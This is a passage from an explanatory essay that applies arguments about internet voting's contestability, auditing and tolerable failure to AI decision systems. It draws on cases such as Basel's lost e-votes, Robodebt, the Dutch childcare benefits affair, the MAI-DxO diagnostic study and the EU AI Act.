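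Sequential methods avoid this problem. They go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published his test in 1945, and Lindeman and Stark use it for the audit that only counts votes in a sample. Newer versions treat the audit as a series of bets. An auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the error rate is below 1%. Each correct decision multiplies her money by 1.005 and each error multiplies it by 0.505. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bets are fair, because

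0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

If the error rate is higher than 1%, she loses money on average. Someone who makes only fair or losing bets has at most one chance in 20 of ever turning one dollar into 20, however long she plays. So if the auditor reaches $20, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, even if she checked her winnings after every claim.

This freedom requires a larger sample. She needs 601 correct decisions in a row instead of 299, and about 137 more for each error. With larger bets, she would need fewer decisions if she found no errors, but an error would set her back further. Ian Waudby-Smith, Stark and Aaditya Ramdas applied the same mathematics to risk-limiting audits in 2021.

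The auditor can also bet in the other direction, to check whether the system has got worse. Each error then multiplies her dollar by 5 and each correct decision by about 0.96, which is again a fair bet if the error rate is 1%. If the system begins to get 5% of claims wrong, she will reach $20 after just under 90 audits on average, or about 11 working days. But if it makes no errors in her first 100 audits, she will have less than two cents left and will take much longer to detect a later problem. So she has to start again with a new dollar from time to time, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

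Podkopaev and Ramdas developed such methods in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their alarm is designed to go off when the error rate rises, but not in response to harmless changes in the data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses bets to test whether a model in use treats two groups differently. The agency could use such a test to compare claimants with and without a particular disease.

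These methods depend on learning the right answer to each audited decision. The agency can get an examiner's answer the next day, so an alarm would come within weeks. A hospital that bet on interval cancers would get its alarm about two years late, and a court that bet on the people it detained would never get one.

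## Proving an error and putting it right

Once a check detects an error, someone still has to convince other people that it is real and then repair the damage. According to the sixth premise of the case against internet voting, a voter who sees that the software changed her vote can't prove it, and officials who believed her couldn't work out who had really won.

### Contestable and defensible systems

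A voting system is software-independent if someone could detect a wrong result. Appel and colleagues object that this definition leaves out who detects the error and what happens next. Suppose a voter chooses Alice and notices that the ballot-marking device has printed Bob's name. She has detected an error but can't prove it, because voting is secret and nobody else saw where she touched the screen. By the time the paper comes out, the screen usually no longer shows her choices, and if it did, malicious software could change them to match the paper. Most places also forbid her to film herself voting, because she could show the film to a vote buyer.

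Appel and colleagues therefore define two further properties. A voting system is contestable if it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software fault makes the outcome wrong. It is defensible if, whenever the outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is right, whatever went wrong along the way. It is strongly defensible if officials can also correct a wrong outcome, with public evidence, using only that election's ballots and records.

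If a system isn't contestable, a wrong result can stand even though some voters know it's wrong. Park and colleagues include contestability among five minimum requirements for a secure election. The system must also be defensible, or officials can't refute a losing candidate who claims that a correct result is false.

According to Appel and colleagues, the only practical technology that is both contestable and strongly defensible is hand-marked paper ballots that officials store securely, count by machine and audit by hand. If the scanner miscounts, a recount can reveal the error in front of witnesses.

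An error can also be provable but impossible to correct. In Prêt à Voter, a cryptographic voting system, the voter detaches the list of candidates from her marks before the ballot is scanned. With voters' help, auditors could prove that somebody had tampered with the blank ballots, but Appel and colleagues point out that no recount could then reliably recover the true result.

### Five complaints

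Suppose that 100,000 people vote online, 1% of them check their votes properly, and malware alters 500 votes. The same calculation as for the Benaloh challenge gives a 99.3% chance that at least one person notices, so a vendor could truthfully say that voters would almost certainly detect the attack. But only about five voters can be expected to notice, and each would have only her word as evidence.

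Some voters will also complain by mistake, because they tapped the wrong name or misremember what they chose. If one voter in 10,000 does this, officials can expect about ten complaints when nothing is wrong and 15 when malware has altered 500 votes.

Annulling every election with at least 15 complaints would annul about 8% of the sound ones and let almost half of the altered ones stand. Raising the threshold to 20 complaints would mean hardly ever annulling a sound election, but about 88% of the altered ones would stand.

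These figures assume that everyone who complains is honest. If officials accepted unproved complaints, anyone who found 20 people willing to lie could cancel an election they expected to lose, without writing any malware. Appel and colleagues conclude that no responsible authority would adopt such a rule. They add that a new election on the same system might end the same way.

Officials could investigate instead. Examining the machines might reveal malware, but finding nothing wouldn't prove there had been none. The complaints might not point to any particular machine, either. In Appel and colleagues' example, one voter in 400 asks for a new ballot. Georgia's machines were expected to serve about 260 voters each, so roughly half of them would get no complaint.

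The argument is weaker for larger attacks. If malware altered 5,000 votes, officials could expect about 60 complaints instead of ten, and honest mistakes would be very unlikely to explain them. Officials would have good reason to suspect either malware or an organised group of liars, but they still couldn't tell which it was or find out who won.

A polling place can give a voter a new ballot without asking her to prove anything, but in the example with five complaints, giving those five voters new ballots would leave the other 495 votes altered.

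### The votes that Basel could not open

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had almost the opposite problem in March 2026, when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong but nobody could correct it.

About 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online in the national referendums of 8 March, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). On 5 March, during a preparatory step, officials discovered that they might not be able to decrypt the votes because they couldn't read the USB stick that held the key. They tried three sticks, each with the correct code, and none worked.

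Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton announced the problem the next day, when the electronic ballot box held about 1,800 votes. By the close of voting it held 2,048. Officials encouraged affected voters to bring a paper ballot to the town hall or go to a polling station, but admitted that many couldn't. One woman abroad asked for replacement papers as soon as she heard, but the canton told her it was too late. Officials delayed publishing the final result until 21 March, the last permitted date, in case somebody could open the ballot box, but the votes were never counted.

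This was a loss of availability. The votes still existed, but they were encrypted to keep them secret, and the officials who were supposed to count them could not decrypt them. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a vote, and the canton said it saw no sign of manipulation by outsiders.

Prosecutors were less sure that it was an accident. They opened a criminal investigation after police specialists found indications of what they called “an initial suspicion of electoral fraud”, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. Such a suspicion justifies an investigation but does not establish fraud. Deliberately destroying the key could also interfere with a vote without changing any ballots.

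Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by an independent researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in Swiss Post's system, speculates that somebody entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. It offers no direct evidence for this, but it is right that three separate accidents are hard to believe. If each stick had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. The common cause could still be innocent, such as a mistake in preparing the sticks.

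The canton also commissioned an external investigation and suspended its online voting trial until the end of 2026. In late November, Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) still described the cause only as a technical fault.

Other cantons continued to offer online voting. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau reviewed their procedures and took extra precautions. According to its *Media releases*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery authorised all three for the June vote because it considered a repeat very unlikely. Five cantons offered online voting on 29 November, and Graubünden plans to extend it from 28 of its 100 municipalities to 48.

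One voter, who lives across the border in Alsace, filed a formal complaint. On 17 March the Basel government agreed that the failure had violated her political rights, but her vote still didn't count. She appealed to the Federal Supreme Court because she also wanted the government to address her charge that its officials had neglected their duty of care. Inside IT reports that the court refused to hear the appeal because the government had already given her the finding she asked for.

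The missing votes did not change the result of any referendum. Officials could be sure of this because they knew how many votes were missing, and 2,048 uncounted votes can change a lead by at most 2,048. If malware alters an unknown number of votes, nobody can do this calculation.

An affected voter asked what would happen if the yes and no votes were only a thousand apart. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of parliament, said an extremely close vote would have to be repeated, Swissinfo reports.

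Strong software independence adds to the weaker kind a way to correct the errors it detects, which Basel lacked. Officials detected the failure three days before the vote, but they had no other record from which to recover the votes. If those 2,048 people had sent paper ballots, a broken USB stick might have delayed the count, but people could still have read the ballots. Strictly, the original definition covers only software, and this fault was apparently in hardware.

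Some of these votes would have been lost on paper too. Swiss citizens abroad want to vote online largely because their ballots often arrive too late by mail. But every online vote in the canton was lost because one key was lost, whereas a late letter loses only one vote.

### Reopening a named person's case

Appel and colleagues write only about elections, but their definitions can be adapted to AI decisions. A decision is contestable if a person who spots an error in it can prove the error to someone with the power to change the decision. A correct decision is defensible if the organisation can show an outsider that it was correct.

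Errors at the invented benefits agency can be easier to prove and correct than errors at an election office. If the agency's system overlooks an old hospital record, the claimant can show her copy to a tribunal, and the agency can reopen her claim.

False complaints are also much less of a problem. If 1,000 refused claimants complain and only 100 are right, examiners can open the 1,000 files and pay those 100. Election officials can't sort complaints this way, so they have to either believe the complainants as a group or ignore them all.

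However, the claimant may never get that far. If the refusal letter doesn't mention AI, she has no reason to suspect that the same fault affected other people. Her hospital may have destroyed the record, or the agency may refuse to show her what it had on file. She may also have to prove the error herself, even though the agency never had to prove that its decision was correct.

A claimant who wins an appeal is in one respect like a voter who gets a new ballot, because the appeal corrects only her own case. If the system wrongly refuses 5,000 people, 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency will correct 400 decisions and leave 4,600 wrong. To correct the rest, somebody has to find out why those 400 people won and search for other claims with the same fault.

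### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. People's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only their income over a longer period, usually a year. The scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The government would assume she had earned that average while she was reporting no income, and would demand repayment of money she didn't owe.

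Her payslips would have proved the error, if she still had them. The government asked people to account for earnings from several years earlier, and used the average if they couldn't. It had always kept records of its payments to them, but it left them to find the evidence of earnings that its calculation lacked.

Some people did prove their cases. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself establish a debt. The department did not appeal against rulings like this, but continued the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other people who received the same demands could not learn from them. In Appel and colleagues' terms, individuals could detect and even correct the error, but doing so produced no public evidence.

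In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The government could return this money because it knew whom it had taken the money from. In 2020 it agreed to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. But by then a royal commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

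### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. A family could lose its benefit for the whole year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

From 2013 the authority used a learned model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores for mistakes. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled was unlawful and discriminatory. The model did not determine how much anyone owed, and parents didn't know it existed.

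Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Better evidence might not have helped them. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that one failed condition could cancel the whole benefit, so a mother could prove that she had paid for nearly all the care and still lose. The right to contest a decision gives people little protection if the judge applies the same mistaken rule as the agency.

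The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected families in care at some point. Statistics Netherlands did not find that the affair had caused these placements, since comparable families also had high rates. If it did cause any of them, compensation could not restore the years those families spent apart.

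### Asking before acting

A British case from 2025 shows why it matters when an organisation asks for evidence. HMRC, the tax authority, compared child benefit records with border data to find parents who had moved abroad. It suspended payments to about 23,500 families and asked them to prove that they still lived in Britain. Many had only been on holiday, and the data didn't show their return.

Like Robodebt, this system compared records and did not use a learned model. HMRC apologised and changed its procedure. It now checks tax records for signs that a parent is working in Britain, and gives families a month to reply before it stops paying. The border data may be as unreliable as before, but a parent who can correct a mistake within that month loses no money.

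Voters have a much stricter time limit, because they can't replace a wrong printout once it is in the scanner. How long an error in an AI decision can be corrected depends on the kind of harm.

| What went wrong | What someone can still put right | What nobody can restore |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner miscounted paper ballots | The result, with a hand count | Little, if the count comes before the winner takes office |
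| Malware altered enough online votes to change the result | Only the office, by holding a new election | The original vote |
| An agency refused a benefit or demanded a false debt | The money, with interest | Months of poverty, and sometimes a home |
| A lender refused a good applicant | The loan | The house, if someone else has bought it |
| An employer rejected the best candidate | The application, if the job is still open | The job, once someone else has it |
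| A hospital missed a cancer | The diagnosis | The chance to treat it earlier |
| A court detained someone who would have stayed out of trouble | The detention order | The time in jail |
| An army bombed the wrong building | The target list | The lives of the people inside |

Even harms that look purely financial become harder to reverse with time. Suppose a claimant needs $1,000 a month to live on and has $3,000 in savings. The invented agency wrongly refuses her claim, and she wins her appeal nine months later. The agency then pays her the $9,000 it owes, but her savings ran out after three months, and she may have lost her home in the six months after that. If the agency had paid her during the appeal, it would have spent the same $9,000 on her. But paying everyone who appeals would also mean paying some people who go on to lose, and the agency might not recover that money.

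## How much failure is tolerable, and compared with what

The last premise of the case against internet voting is that a wrong election result is intolerable and that a safer way of voting exists. The critics need both claims, because people put up with serious, irreversible harms when every alternative is worse, but have little reason to accept even a small risk that they could easily avoid.

### Why people bank online

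Advocates often argue that phones safe enough for banking are safe enough for voting. Park and colleagues reply that online banking isn't particularly safe. Criminals steal card numbers and identities all the time, and in 2017 intruders took the personal data of well over 100 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. People bank online anyway because banks can tolerate these failures.

A customer who sees a strange payment on her statement can report it, and the bank can trace it. The bank, the merchant or an insurer usually bears the loss. Suppose fraud takes 10 cents out of every $100 spent by card, and banks earn $2 on the same $100. The banks will accept the fraud, but because it costs them money, they will also measure it and try to reduce it. Cryptocurrency users have much less protection. Park and colleagues note that these users have lost hundreds of millions of dollars, often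 with nobody to reimburse them.

If malware changes a voter's vote, she gets no statement showing the change, and no insurer can give her vote back. Election officials can't work out how many votes are lost this way. Elections also attract hostile governments, which could easily afford an attack. Park and colleagues guess that preparing an attack on Android phones might cost $6 million, compared with the $768 million that one presidential campaign spent in 2016. They reached the rough $6 million figure by multiplying a 2012 price for one unknown flaw, $60,000, by 100.

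Paper elections sometimes fail, so "intolerable" can't mean that an election must never fail. In 2016 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off because officials in 14 districts had mishandled postal votes. Nobody had shown any manipulation, but the irregularities affected about 78,000 votes, more than the winner's lead of about 31,000. Austrians voted again in December and elected the same man. A country can therefore recover from a failed election by repeating it, if people find out that it failed.

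### Five uses of AI on the same scale

Failures in banking are tolerable because the victim notices the loss, someone else pays for it, and money can make up for it. The table applies these three tests to five uses of AI, with a card payment and an online vote for comparison.

| What went wrong | Does the person harmed notice? | Who bears the loss? | Does money repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used a customer's card | Usually, on her statement | The bank, merchant or insurer | Yes |
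| A lender refused a good applicant | She knows of the refusal, but not that it was a mistake | Mostly the applicant | Often, if another lender approves her soon |
| An agency refused a valid benefit claim | She knows of the refusal and may have documents that prove the mistake | The claimant, until she wins an appeal | Partly |
| A hospital missed a disease | Often only when she gets worse | The patient | Sometimes not at all |
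| A court detained someone who would have stayed out of trouble | She may be sure of it, but nobody can show it | The defendant | No |
| An army bombed the wrong building | The survivors do | The people inside | No |
| Malware changed an online vote | No | Everyone the winner governs | No |

By these tests, pretrial detention is most like an election. Lending is most like banking, although a lender has less reason than a bank to look for its mistakes. Fraud losses appear in a bank's accounts, but a lender's accounts don't show the interest that a wrongly refused applicant would have paid.

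The invented benefits agency has an even weaker incentive, because it saves money on every wrongful refusal that nobody appeals. A legislature could change this by making the agency pay, say, $2,000 in compensation on top of the benefit it owes. If all 5,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example were discovered, the agency would owe $10 million in compensation, which would pay for a lot of auditing. But claimants can't find most of these errors themselves, the way a bank's customers find most fraud. If the agency corrected only the 400 refusals that claimants overturned on appeal, it would owe $800,000.

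### Estonia's record

The best evidence for internet voting comes from Estonia, which introduced it in 2005. Online votes made up 24.3% of all votes in the 2011 parliamentary election and 43.8% in 2019. In 2023 they passed half for the first time, with 312,181 votes, or 51%, according to ODIHR (2023), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In the local elections of October 2025, the official site Valimised.ee counted 270,818 online votes out of 594,117, or 45.6%. e-Governance Academy's *Internet voting is a very sticky method of participating in elections* (2021) reports a slightly higher share, 46.9%, for the previous local elections.

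Estonians vote on a computer and identify themselves with a state identity card or its mobile equivalent. They can vote online as often as they like, and only the last vote counts, unless they also vote on paper, which overrides all their online votes. A woman whose husband watches her vote can therefore vote again after he goes out, which she couldn't do with a postal ballot she had already mailed.

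International observers have mostly been favorable. ODIHR found that officials had run online voting professionally and transparently in 2023, with some technical difficulties. Leaders of the nationalist party EKRE said online voting had been used to steal the election but offered no evidence, and the authorities dismissed the party's complaints. The Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) called the October elections, including the online voting, well organised and transparent.

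These verdicts are mainly about how well officials did their work. When a deputy speaker of the Estonian parliament asked whether it was "justified and safe" to keep using the system, ODIHR's *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025) left the decision to Estonia. It pointed out that no voting method fully satisfies every electoral principle. It also recommended that the law set clear criteria for annulling online results, which Estonia still lacked after 20 years of internet voting.

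Põder, an Estonian observer, is much more critical. *Votes without ballots* (Põder, 2023) reports that officials miscounted electronic ballots in 2023 and dealt with the problem through informal procedures that nobody could challenge in court. ODIHR found a related weakness in the system, which would accept a badly formed ballot from a voter with enough programming skill to bypass the official application.

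Public trust is high, but it is poor evidence that votes were counted correctly. Romanov (2026) used interviews and a sorting exercise to study why Estonians trust or distrust online voting. People who trusted it relied on habit, convenience and confidence in institutions, none of which would change if somebody altered votes without being noticed.

Nobody has shown that an attacker changed an Estonian election result. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody altered the votes in a given election. If officials would detect nine such attacks in ten, finding no attack lowers that chance to 0.1%. If they would detect only one in 20, it lowers the chance to 0.95%. Park and colleagues argue that a competent attacker could change an outcome with no realistic risk of detection. To the extent that they are right, two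 decades without a detected fraud are weak evidence that none occurred, though they don't suggest that fraud happened either.

The chance of detection also differs between parts of the system. RIA's *I-voting* (2025), from Estonia's state information authority, reports that nearly 10% of online voters used a phone app to check their votes in the 2024 European election, far more than the 1% assumed in the earlier examples. If malware on voters' computers altered 1,000 votes at random, about 100 of those voters would check, and officials could hardly overlook 100 complaints. An attacker would have to avoid the voters who check or defeat the app too, as examiners did in the laboratory. So Estonia's record is fairly good evidence against crude attacks on voters' computers, but weaker evidence about the counting server, because the app can't show voters what happens to their votes there.

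### Voters whom paper serves badly

The critics' safer method has to work for the people who would otherwise vote online. Nix, who runs the Mobile Voting Project, argues that it often doesn't. She describes a soldier overseas, a rural voter and someone who can't leave home, whose postal ballots arrive too late even though they filled them in on time. She also mentions nurses on double shifts, families that have fled a wildfire, and blind voters, whose phones can read a ballot aloud.

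How well postal voting works also depends on politics. Nix reports that President Trump ordered the Postal Service to deliver ballots only to voters on a federal list, but a judge blocked the order. Nix also reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold state laws that let officials count ballots arriving after Election Day. If one justice in the majority had voted differently, postal voting would have become a worse alternative without any change in the security of phones.

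Voting by mail has security problems too. In 2018 a political operative in North Carolina ran an illegal operation to collect absentee ballots in a congressional race with a margin of about 900 votes. The state board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election. The case supports the claim by critics of internet voting that large-scale fraud on paper tends to be caught, but it also shows that the fraud is sometimes caught only after the election.

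Some of Nix's other evidence is weak. She reports that turnout soared in a water district election in Seattle and that every voter in Denver preferred voting by phone. Turnout in such small contests is usually so low that a few extra voters make a large difference, and people who choose to vote by phone probably like it. Park and colleagues cite studies that found no effect on turnout in Switzerland, a slight fall in Belgium and a slight rise in Canada. Nix also points out that election offices would print every mobile ballot, but the voter never sees that printout.

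Her argument about late ballots is much stronger. Suppose 10,000 people vote from overseas and 3% of their ballots arrive too late, so 300 people lose their votes at every election. If they voted online and there was a 1% chance that an attacker would alter all 10,000 votes, the average loss would be 100 votes.

The critics reply that officials can count late envelopes, but nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. They add that late ballots seldom change the result because they come from supporters of every candidate, while an attacker would change votes in one candidate's favor. Officials can also reduce the delay by sending blank ballots online, so that only completed ballots go by mail.

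That helps the soldier more than it helps a blind voter who lives alone. She can mark the ballot with software at home, but she can't check the printout unaided, and she may need help to sign and mail it. The critics don't have a complete answer for her. A government could let only such voters vote online, so that even a successful attack would affect few votes. But the exception could grow, as it did when Delaware let anyone who was social distancing use OmniBallot.

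### How Switzerland licenses online voting

Switzerland has gone furthest in limiting the risk while letting some citizens vote online. After researchers found the flaws in sVote in 2019, the government dropped its plan to make online voting a regular option. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, most respondents to a consultation liked the idea but thought it was too early. New rules took effect in July 2022, and trials resumed in June 2023 with a redesigned system from Swiss Post.

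Online voting is still officially a trial. No more than 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the national electorate may take part. A canton needs a basic licence from the federal government, valid for about two years, and a separate authorisation from the Chancellery for each vote. In June 2025 the government renewed the licences of four cantons until the vote of 6 June 2027. Because the licences expire, the trials will stop unless the government decides to continue them.

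Swiss Post has to publish the source code and documentation, and it pays outsiders who find flaws. The Chancellery also hires its own independent experts to examine the system and the way Swiss Post and the cantons run it. In their first reports, in April 2022, the experts found that the system had improved significantly but still needed work, some of it substantial. The trials resumed 14 months later.

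The rules also deal with malware on the voter's computer. Before each vote, the voter receives a sheet by mail with a different short code for every possible answer. When she votes yes, the system sends back the code for the answer it received, and she compares it with the code for yes on her sheet. Malware that changed her vote to no can't display the right code, because it has no access to the sheet. If the codes match, she enters another code from the sheet to make the vote final. If they don't, she can stop and vote on paper.

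This doesn't require a second device, and it's easier to understand than the Benaloh challenge. It works only if voters compare the codes, the printers keep them secret, and at least one of the servers that jointly produce them is honest. Malware could also show the voter false instructions to type in all her codes. A citizen abroad still has to receive the sheet by mail, but she doesn't have to mail anything back.

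Swiss licensing is probably the strictest example of officials certifying something that critics say nobody can certify, and its record is mixed. Publishing the code and hiring independent experts exposed flaws before voters used the new systems, but the stricter rules didn't prevent Basel-Stadt from losing its electronic votes in March 2026. Three days after that vote, the Chancellery said it had no concrete reason to question further trials, although nobody yet knew what had gone wrong.

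The limit on participation also gives little protection when a vote is close. In 2015 Swiss voters approved a new broadcasting fee by fewer than 4,000 votes out of more than two million. Switching 2,000 votes could have reversed that result, and a limit of 10% of the electorate allows more than half a million online voters. A limit low enough to protect such a close result would exclude most of the people who want to vote online. The 10% limit does make most results safe, because an attacker who controlled every online vote still couldn't overcome a large majority.

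### When the alternative is a person

Critics of internet voting can point to paper ballots as a better alternative. A benefits agency that gives up its AI system usually goes back to human examiners, who also make mistakes. The reasons an examiner writes down may not be the ones behind her decision, and nobody can inspect her brain to check.

Felten argued in CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people* that computer decisions are often easier to check than human ones. A person whose decision may have been biased against a disadvantaged group can lie about her reasons, or honestly believe she was fair when she wasn't. With an algorithm, an auditor can confirm that it never received information about group membership, or rerun it with only that fact changed. Felten thinks that when people complain about opaque algorithms, the problem is usually that an organisation has chosen to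 keep the algorithm or the data secret.

The ability to repeat a decision is a real advantage. The agency can have a model decide a claim again as if the claimant were a man, and do this 1,000 times in an afternoon, whereas it can't ask an examiner to forget the claim and start over. Felten also claims that people can trace how an algorithm got from the input to the answer, but this applies better to a program with written rules than to a large neural network.

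Readers who commented on his post raised two good objections. The first was that a learned model can infer group membership from a combination of other facts, so removing or changing one field proves little. The second was that a difference of one percentage point would be hard to detect. By a rough calculation, if the agency approves about half of all claims, an auditor would need around 39,000 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. It would be at least as hard to find among human examiners, who each decide only 2,000 claims a year.

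The other objection was that organisations use algorithms to make their decisions look neutral and to refuse exceptions. Felten agreed, but replied that treating algorithms as inherently mysterious only helps them do this. A model can be easier to audit than a person, as Felten says, but only if the organisation lets outsiders test it. An organisation can refuse by claiming that the model is a trade secret, whereas an examiner can't use that claim to stop her colleagues from noticing a strange decision.

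### Doctors and a diagnostic system

In medicine, researchers have compared AI directly with people. On 22 October 2026 the journal Science published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates a language model as if it were a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), accompanied the study. In a simulated case, the system starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. General physicians worked through the same kind of simulation.

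EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians were right 47% of the time. A version that ordered cheaper tests still got 81% of the complex cases right.

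In an earlier version of the study, which Microsoft released in 2025, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians couldn't use textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues' advice, and that 21 were too few to support broad conclusions. The new study partly answers these objections. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which leaves a gap of 47 points. But the physicians still worked alone, and a general physician would normally consult a specialist about a puzzling case.

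The complex cases are also unusual, and the journal chose them because they were difficult and instructive. None of the patients turned out to be healthy, so these cases can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. Such false alarms could do a lot of harm in ordinary practice. If 990 of 1,000 patients with headaches have nothing serious and the system wrongly suspects a rare disease in 5% of them, about 50 people will have unnecessary tests. The emergency cases are more typical, but they are simulations too, and EconoTimes notes that the study didn't measure treatment or patient outcomes.

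Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Another study in Science had already found that an older OpenAI model outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including some real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat such models as a source of second opinions until trials with real patients confirm the benefit. Microsoft plans such a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with those physicians make independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will take place in emergency waiting rooms.

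### When a better average is enough

MAI-DxO got about 52 of the 304 complex cases wrong, and a patient can't tell from that average whether it would get her case wrong. But doctors already rely on averages. They have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how the drugs work, because patients who need surgery do much better with them. They don't have to explain why the drug worked on a particular patient, but someone monitors each patient during surgery.

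The same reasoning can justify an AI system whose individual decisions nobody can check, if somebody has properly measured its average performance. That requires correct answers from an independent source, for cases like the ones the system will decide. Diagnosis can often meet this condition, as the mammography trial did, but internet voting can't, because without an independent record nobody can say how often the right candidate won an online election. A court's records also can't show how often it was right about the people it detained.

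The people whom the system replaces should be tested in the same way as the system. An agency that measures its model's error rate but assumes that its examiners were right can easily reject a system that would have helped. It can also approve a system that is worse than its examiners if it judges them by their worst decisions. Auditors should re-decide a random sample of the model's decisions and of the examiners' decisions.

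An average can also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose that examiners get 6,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims wrong each year and the AI system gets 4,000 wrong, including 1,000 difficult claims that both get wrong. Changing to the system helps 5,000 people and harms 3,000 whose claims an examiner would have decided correctly. A claimant with no reason to think her case is unusual should still prefer the system, since her risk of a wrong decision falls from 6% to 4%.

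Suppose the system makes fewer errors than examiners on average, but wrongly refuses a quarter of claimants with a rare disease, while examiners wrongly refuse only 6% of them. The better average gives a claimant with that disease no reason to accept the system. It justifies using the system only if the system also does better for each group of people who could know in advance that they face a higher risk. The agency could send claims from groups for which the system does worse to examiners and let the system decide the rest.

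Some decisions require more than high average accuracy because the organisation has to prove something about the individual. Suppose that 1% of the agency's 100,000 claimants are cheating, and that a system correctly classifies 99% of the cheats and 99% of the honest people. It will flag 990 cheats and 990 honest people, so half of the people it flags are innocent even though it classifies 99% of claimants correctly. The system may be a good way to choose which files to investigate, but its result can't justify a penalty without evidence from the claimant's file.

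An election needs evidence about the particular result for a similar reason. Even if someone could show that online voting picked the right winner slightly more often than paper, a losing candidate could still reasonably ask how anyone knew it had done so this time. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can at least get a biopsy or see whether the treatment works.

The system can also lose its better average as claims change and vendors update their models. The agency would notice this sooner if it kept sending a randomly chosen tenth of its claims to human examiners and had auditors re-decide a sample of the claims decided by the examiners and a sample of those decided by the system. Deciding that tenth would take five of the original 50 examiners, at 2,000 claims each, and the agency would still have some people who know how to do the work if the system had to be switched off.

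## What AI certification now requires, measured against these conditions

None of the main schemes for approving AI would require the benefits agency to keep human examiners or re-decide a sample of its claims. As of late 2026, their requirements mostly concern the system and the company that makes it. The European Union regulates AI according to its use, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some AI as medical devices. A few companies have begun to let outsiders examine their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones).

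### The European AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has two lists of high-risk AI. Annex III covers uses such as deciding who gets public benefits or credit, screening job applicants, and assisting police and courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, so it doesn't apply to a military system that recommends targets.

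For almost every use in Annex III, the developer assesses its own system. It checks the system against the Act's requirements, writes technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to test the system before it goes on sale. The exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need approval from a notified body unless the developer fully follows official European standards. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has authorised to assess products. The developer chooses and pays it.

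The Act limits outside assessment, at least at first. Lawmakers explained that they did this because the existing certifiers' experience was in product safety, and AI in areas like benefits carries different risks.

If the invented benefits agency were in Europe, it and its vendor would have four duties that bear on the case against internet voting:

- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and the agency must keep the logs for at least six months. The claimant in the earlier example won her appeal after nine months. Unless another law required the agency to keep the log longer, it could have deleted it by then.
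- **Human oversight.** The vendor must design the system so that a person can understand its output and override it. The Act mentions automation bias by name, but it requires only that overseers be aware of it. Nobody has to measure how many errors they catch.
- **Accuracy.** The system must be "appropriately" accurate, and the vendor must state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum.
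- **Explanation.** The agency must tell claimants that it uses the system. A claimant who is refused can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products.

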